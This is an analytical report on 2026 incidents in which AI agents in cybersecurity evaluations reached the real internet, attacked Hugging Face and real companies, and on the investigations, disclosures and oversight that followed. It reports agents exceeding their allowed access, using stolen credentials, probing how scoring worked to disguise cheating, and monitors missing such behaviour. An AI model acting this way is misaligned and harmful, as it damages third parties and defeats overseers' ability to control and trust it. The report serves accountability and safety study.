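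Even this limited investigation changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could disguise their cheating. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the agents were trying to evade.

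Kahn cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation this way. The comparison is fair, but air crash investigators don't need an invitation. OpenAI could have invited nobody, and the public would know less. The limits are a good reason to give an outside body the power to investigate, but a weaker reason to criticise OpenAI for letting METR in.

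### What did Anthropic find when it looked?

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs and began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next day.

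In each case, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, Claude did have access.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems.
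- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic took about a day to find these cases once it looked, but the earliest dated from April. The two victims it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might have stayed unknown for much longer.

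In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January. Rep. Casar's office therefore had good reason to ask whether the company could rule out further cases. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July, and found no other incidents of similar severity.

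A warning had come much earlier, in April, when Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported that the model had got around network restrictions and reached the internet in about 0.01 percent of training episodes. Anthropic was building up its monitoring of internal agents at the time, but later acknowledged that this work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

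OpenAI's monitoring had the same gap. Both companies watched their employees' coding agents more closely than they watched tests in which models were told to hack with the usual safeguards removed. They presumably considered the tests safe because the targets were supposed to be fictional.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly in the test set-up. In a later assessment, it concluded that the models had been misaligned in two ways: they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

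Some of the new evidence came from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through the original transcript and changed what it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had cited the internal research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. But that model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

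Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that made its models look worse. It also admitted that its first explanation relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

METR is to investigate the four incidents on better terms than it had at OpenAI. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

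### Who was told?

Once the companies understood what had happened, they told the victims fairly quickly. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and the public a day later. Anthropic contacted the three organisations three days after identifying the incidents and published its account three days after that.

It is less clear what developers told the authorities. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI about another case, in which agents hijacked a German wiki. EU law requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline.

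After the Hugging Face attack, Casar and Rep. Pat Ryan, another Democrat, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. OpenAI had disclosed in a 28 July update that its models accessed four accounts on other services during the attack, and "a few" more in other evaluations. It said it had found nothing else as severe, but it didn't name the services or describe the other evaluations.

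### What did the companies change?

OpenAI first had to make sure the models had stopped. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. Six days later they shut down another checkpoint they had overlooked, which suggests that OpenAI didn't have a complete list of where its unreleased models were running.

OpenAI paused some training that summer. It also began to require monitoring of models' written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

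The most useful change may be the new rule for the most severe alerts: staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, on-call staff let the run continue even though the alert was genuine. Under the new rule they would have had to pause it, provided that OpenAI classed the alert as one of the most severe. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

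Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review or better monitoring.

During the pause, Anthropic built a system that detects when a model tries to leave its test environment, blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

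Anthropic's rules for outside testers address two causes. Testers should tell a model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access, which may be false. They should also confirm that each task has a solution. That check matters because, in OpenAI's data, the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that its models had never solved made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

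The new monitoring has weaknesses. Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents and found that the live blocking system worked reliably. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. Kahn raises a related doubt about OpenAI's plans, since Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who took part in the investigation, found that AI analysis of the transcripts often missed key details. Monitoring is easier than that analysis, though, because it only requires detecting that something is wrong, not explaining what 1,200 agents were doing.

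### Avoidable mistakes or models outgrowing their safeguards?

Many security experts blamed the people who set up the tests. Aviv Nahum of Above Security called the incidents "preventable security mistakes" in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argued that the company had neglected basic engineering practices. In her view, talk of rogue models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products sound powerful.

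Plenty of evidence supports this view. Anthropic could have prevented its incidents by checking whether the test machines were online. OpenAI had monitoring that it didn't use, and its staff missed or dismissed several warnings. When OpenAI later ran similar tests with the instructions and software it uses in its public products, its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

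Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that other researchers think better security won't be enough and that similar incidents will happen as agents become more capable. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, and within about two days of staff rebuilding the service, the agents were communicating and online again.

The first explanation is better for Anthropic's tests, and for why OpenAI took so long to respond. The second is better for how OpenAI's agents got out in the first place. But the two are compatible, because a stronger model makes an ordinary mistake more expensive. Suppose a company runs 1,000 test environments and sets up each one correctly 99.9 percent of the time. The chance that at least one has a fault is

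1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

With a weak model, the fault may not matter, because the model never finds it or can't exploit it. A stronger model might find it and attack a real company. The engineers' error rate would then no longer be acceptable, even though it had not risen.

The incidents during staff use are harder to blame on test set-up. Employees gave Mythos Preview ordinary jobs, sometimes with explicit warnings, and it still did things they hadn't wanted. Better permissions could have prevented some of the damage, such as the loss of colleagues' evaluations. But staff gave the model more freedom and checked it less often because it was usually reliable, and removing that freedom would take away much of the model's usefulness.

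Keeping the strongest models internal, as some employees later proposed, would not have protected Hugging Face, because its main attacker was a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

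## How complete and reliable is the public record?

OpenAI told the public about its unreleased research model only after the model had attacked Hugging Face. If the model had stayed inside its test environment, outsiders might never have heard of it. Assessing the public record therefore means considering what companies leave out as well as whether what they publish is true.

### What has each developer disclosed?

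Charnock and colleagues provide a useful yardstick for the public record, a list of 15 questions that a developer could answer about the models it uses for privileged tasks. The questions cover what the models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and how the company governs their use. Under the proposal, developers would report at least every 90 days, and sooner if their internal use changed significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details.

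No developer has published anything that complete. The table shows what companies have disclosed, or reporters have learned, on six basic points.

| Developer | Models in use | First staff use | Scale | Purposes | Checks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public Claude models, Mythos Preview, Model 2 | 24 February 2026 for Mythos Preview | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Coding, research, data generation, security | Review before staff use; monitoring | A few dozen in staff use of Mythos Preview; four in cyber tests |
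| OpenAI | Public models, internal Astra, unnamed research models | Astra by 1 August 2026; no exact dates | Nearly 98% of staff used Codex by June 2026 | Coding, research, legal work, recruiting | Alignment tests; monitoring of tool use | Hugging Face attack; a model withdrawn from staff |
| Google | Gemini, including custom versions | None known | Over 40,000 engineers used coding agents weekly in April 2026 | Coding, data centres, chip design, mathematics | Tests of AlphaEvolve's results; policy on large-scale internal use | None known |
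| Meta | Its own models and rivals' models | None known | Agents helped with 93% of code changes by September 2026 | Coding, office tasks | Policy requires tests before controlled deployments | Press report of more software bugs |
| Microsoft | GPT-5.6 by default | None known | 20–30% of code in some projects in April 2025 | Coding | None known | None known |
| xAI | Grok | None known | Every post on X, according to Musk | Choosing what X's users see | None known | None known |
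| Z.ai | None known | None known | None known | None known | Some protection against threats from internal use | None known |
| Alibaba | None known | None known | None known | Documents and notes | None known | None known |
| DeepSeek | Internal version of R1 | None known | None known | Training data | None known | None known |

Most of the public record on Anthropic and OpenAI comes from the companies themselves, but much of what outsiders know about Meta and Microsoft comes from leaked memos. xAI has the widest gap between policy and practice. Its policy anticipates disclosures about internal AI use, but no public disclosure has been found.

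A company marked "None known" may still have disclosed internal use, because such disclosures sometimes appear in documents about something else. DeepSeek's entry, for example, comes from the 2024 technical report on its V3 model, which mentions using an internal version of its R1 reasoning model to generate training data. Z.ai's entry comes from the Future of Life Institute, which also found that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published safety framework.

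The institute's July 2026 grades for information sharing follow a similar order. Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D, and DeepSeek a D−. These grades also cover subjects such as lobbying, so they are only a rough check on the table.

The incidents column is the easiest to misread, because an empty cell could mean either that a company's models did nothing wrong or that the company never searched for incidents. Anthropic could report that it had found no further cases as severe only because it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts.

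Charnock and colleagues would start with four of their questions, which they think reveal a lot with little burden on companies. One is which worrying behaviours a developer monitors and how it plans to respond, and another is about safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have partly answered both, but they gave much of the detail only after the incidents of summer 2026. A third is how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Anthropic answered this thoroughly for Mythos Preview, while OpenAI has given only remarks such as its description of the Navier–Stokes model.

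It remains unclear what proportion of changes to a developer's training systems human experts review, and how they review them. No developer in the table is known to have published that proportion. Anthropic publishes how much of its code Claude writes, but outsiders can infer little about risk from that percentage unless they also know how much of the important code a person has checked. For example, a developer whose model writes 80 percent of its code could be safer than one whose model writes 30 percent, if people carefully review every change to training at the first and none at the second.

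### Should the February risk report have covered Mythos Preview?

Anthropic published a risk report on 24 February 2026, the day it first gave its staff access to Mythos Preview. The report named Opus 4.6 as the model that staff used most. After the Mythos Preview system card disclosed the date of staff access in April, a critic asked whether the report should have covered the new model too.

Anthropic had updated its Responsible Scaling Policy on the same day in February. The policy requires a risk report to cover every model publicly deployed when the report comes out, but an internal model only when Anthropic determines that it could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

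There is a good case that Mythos Preview met that description. The 24-hour review had found it much better than its predecessor at hiding a side task from a monitor, so Anthropic had evidence of greater danger before it let staff use the model.

But the policy depends on what Anthropic had determined, not on what a critic could reasonably conclude from the same evidence. The review had found no coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic later admitted that it hadn't understood how risky the early versions were. Anthropic also hasn't published the time of the report or of the staff access that day, so it is unclear which came first.

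Anthropic seems unlikely to have arranged the dates to keep Mythos Preview out of the report, though some readers suspected this. If that had been its aim, it could have waited until 25 February to give staff the model, and nobody could then have argued that the report should cover it.

Anthropic is not known to have replied publicly to the critic. The company published a separate risk update on Mythos Preview in April, when it announced the model.

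Anthropic probably kept to the wording of its policy, but that wording gives it too much discretion. The company has to decide whether a new model is risky enough to mention when it has the least experience with that model. As a result, someone who read the risk report in March would have thought Opus 4.6 was the strongest model in use at Anthropic, when staff had been using a much stronger one for weeks. Even one sentence disclosing that staff had begun using a more capable model would have corrected that impression. Under the rule Charnock and colleagues propose, the start of staff use would probably have counted as a significant change and required a new report.

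METR (2026) reviewed the same February report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". With only 16 respondents, one answer is about 6 percent of the sample. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its finding of very low risk. METR still agreed with the finding because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

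METR could check the argument more closely than the public could. METR noted in its updated review that it also drew on evidence from an earlier review of Anthropic's work. For that earlier review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version of the report it was reviewing and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Why does the bad news come later?

Failures can take longer than successes to reach the public record because somebody has to notice them first. A company can announce a success whenever it likes, and a product launch is usually the best time. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's capabilities 42 days after staff got the model, but it took about seven months to find the January incident involving Opus 4.6.

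This delay makes the most recent months look safer than they were. Suppose a company has one serious incident at the start of every month, and discovers and publishes each one six months later. By the end of December, it will have published only the incidents from January to June. A reader would see six incidents in the first half of the year and none in the second, and might conclude that the company had fixed the problem, even though incidents had continued at the same rate.

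Companies that search harder for incidents may find more to report and so look worse at first. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely, since they might then have to report what they found. Readers can reduce this disincentive by asking how each company searched before comparing incident counts.

Employees' accounts have their own biases. The employer usually chooses which engineers are named in its launch posts, and it is unlikely to choose ones who dislike the product. Anonymous sources choose to speak, often because something worries or angers them. A good reporter will check that they work where they say they do, but readers can't check this or tell whether two sources are repeating the same rumour. With the published usage figures, readers know who produced them but can't inspect the logs behind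 them.

A company may have few leaks even if its staff have a lot to report. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Someone who might face legal action for criticising Meta has a strong reason to stay quiet.

### How much do California's filings add?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of internal-use risk, normally every quarter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence that can inform later policy.

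So far the summaries have given that evidence to officials only. None is known to have become public.

Each large developer must publish a more general document, a framework that describes, among other things, how it reviews safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company and how it handles the risk of a model getting around oversight. The framework contains the company's promises, but it doesn't have to show which models staff are using, when they started using them or the results of the latest assessment.

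The February dispute illustrates the difference. If Anthropic reports by calendar quarter, its summary for January to March should have covered the first five weeks that staff used Mythos Preview. California's officials might then have learned about that use before the public did, or at least received a written account of it, but outsiders can't tell whether either happened.

Charnock and colleagues point out that developers could base public reports on these summaries, with sensitive passages removed. This would take little extra work, since they have to write the summaries anyway.

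They also think developers have little incentive to mislead, because the law creates a written record that others can later use against them. This argument is reasonable for outright lies, which an incident or a whistleblower could expose, but less reassuring for omissions. An official who has only the company's summary has nothing to compare it with, and may not know that a model is missing from it.

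### What can METR publish about Anthropic?

Embedded evaluators can provide that comparison because they see a company's models and records directly. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for internal use. By then, a misaligned model could already have interfered with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine through an API.

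Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

The terms give METR more freedom than it had before. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

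For its first big report from inside Anthropic, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on computing, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

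METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

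For METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the risk report, whereas METR's embedded team had seen much more confidential material. Deeper access can therefore lead to a report that is more heavily redacted but better informed.

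METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told its evaluators. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it had plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

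The public sentence was defensible, but it left out the most important doubt, which was that Anthropic might already have reached the threshold its safety policy sets at roughly a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public knew that the private report was less certain than the public sentence only because of an outside evaluator.

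### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR can't hold Anthropic to account. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where such ties could disqualify an auditor. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end its access at any time.

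METR's November reports counter part of this criticism, since a captured evaluator would hardly have told the public that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold. Staffing may also improve, because METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

The objection about authority still holds because a developer can send embedded evaluators home. Banks can't do that to the supervisors regulators place inside them, although Dario Amodei has compared the two roles. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes including embedded evaluators in a law, which could remove this weakness if it gave them a right to stay.

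A different worry applies even if METR is completely independent. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young to have a standard way to verify safety claims. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When experts could reasonably interpret the same evidence differently, a trusted evaluator's verdict is a poor substitute for letting other researchers see the evidence.

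Some secrecy is still sensible. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but every outside organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another place they could be stolen from. Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence about model behaviour, which is often less useful to a competitor than details of training or computing.

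### What can OpenAI's evaluators see and publish?

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The pilot that OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower, and its four groups have different tasks and terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Known limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff spend four months checking whether models try to subvert oversight | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential details to be removed |
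| Goodfire | Analyses the inner workings of models during training | Publishes findings as work progresses, but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Subject to OpenAI's protocol on publication and disclosure periods |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks judging OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |

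Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is the most relevant to staff use, because one of its four questions is whether models subvert controls during internal deployment. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

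That rule has some merit, since an employee's casual remark may be wrong. But it also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence that is hardest to get elsewhere. If an engineer tells Apollo that staff routinely ignore a certain alarm, but the logs don't show it and OpenAI won't confirm it, the public will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm an unspecified claim.

Transluce is the most open about what it can't do. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, and states that this is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further requests. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

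OpenAI's terms bar Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, which is the most important restriction for anyone interested in internal use. If Transluce found a serious fault in an internal model that thousands of staff rely on, it could not tell the public unless OpenAI released the model or changed the terms. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so someone with power over the company should still learn of the fault.

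Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

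Slack access would have been useful in the Hugging Face case, where the main question was what staff knew and whom they told. OpenAI has good reasons not to open every private conversation to outsiders, but it could let them search the channels where staff discuss alerts and incidents.

Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it will probably add less to the public record than the other three groups' work.

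According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice for security flaws, which attackers could otherwise use, but it means the public may again learn of a failure some time after the company does.

Outsiders had tested one of OpenAI's internal safeguards before the pilot. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's agents and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. These short exercises are among the best available evidence on internal checks, because the testers tried to defeat the safeguards instead of reading descriptions of them.

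### What will the auditor deadline add?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House set dates for this pledge. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before those standards are available.

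Anthropic already has evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI presents its pilot as a way of meeting the accord. The deadline could therefore make the most difference at Google, Meta and xAI, where outsiders have seen much less. But a company can hire an auditor without letting it publish anything. The deadline does not apply to Microsoft or the Chinese developers, which are not among the six.
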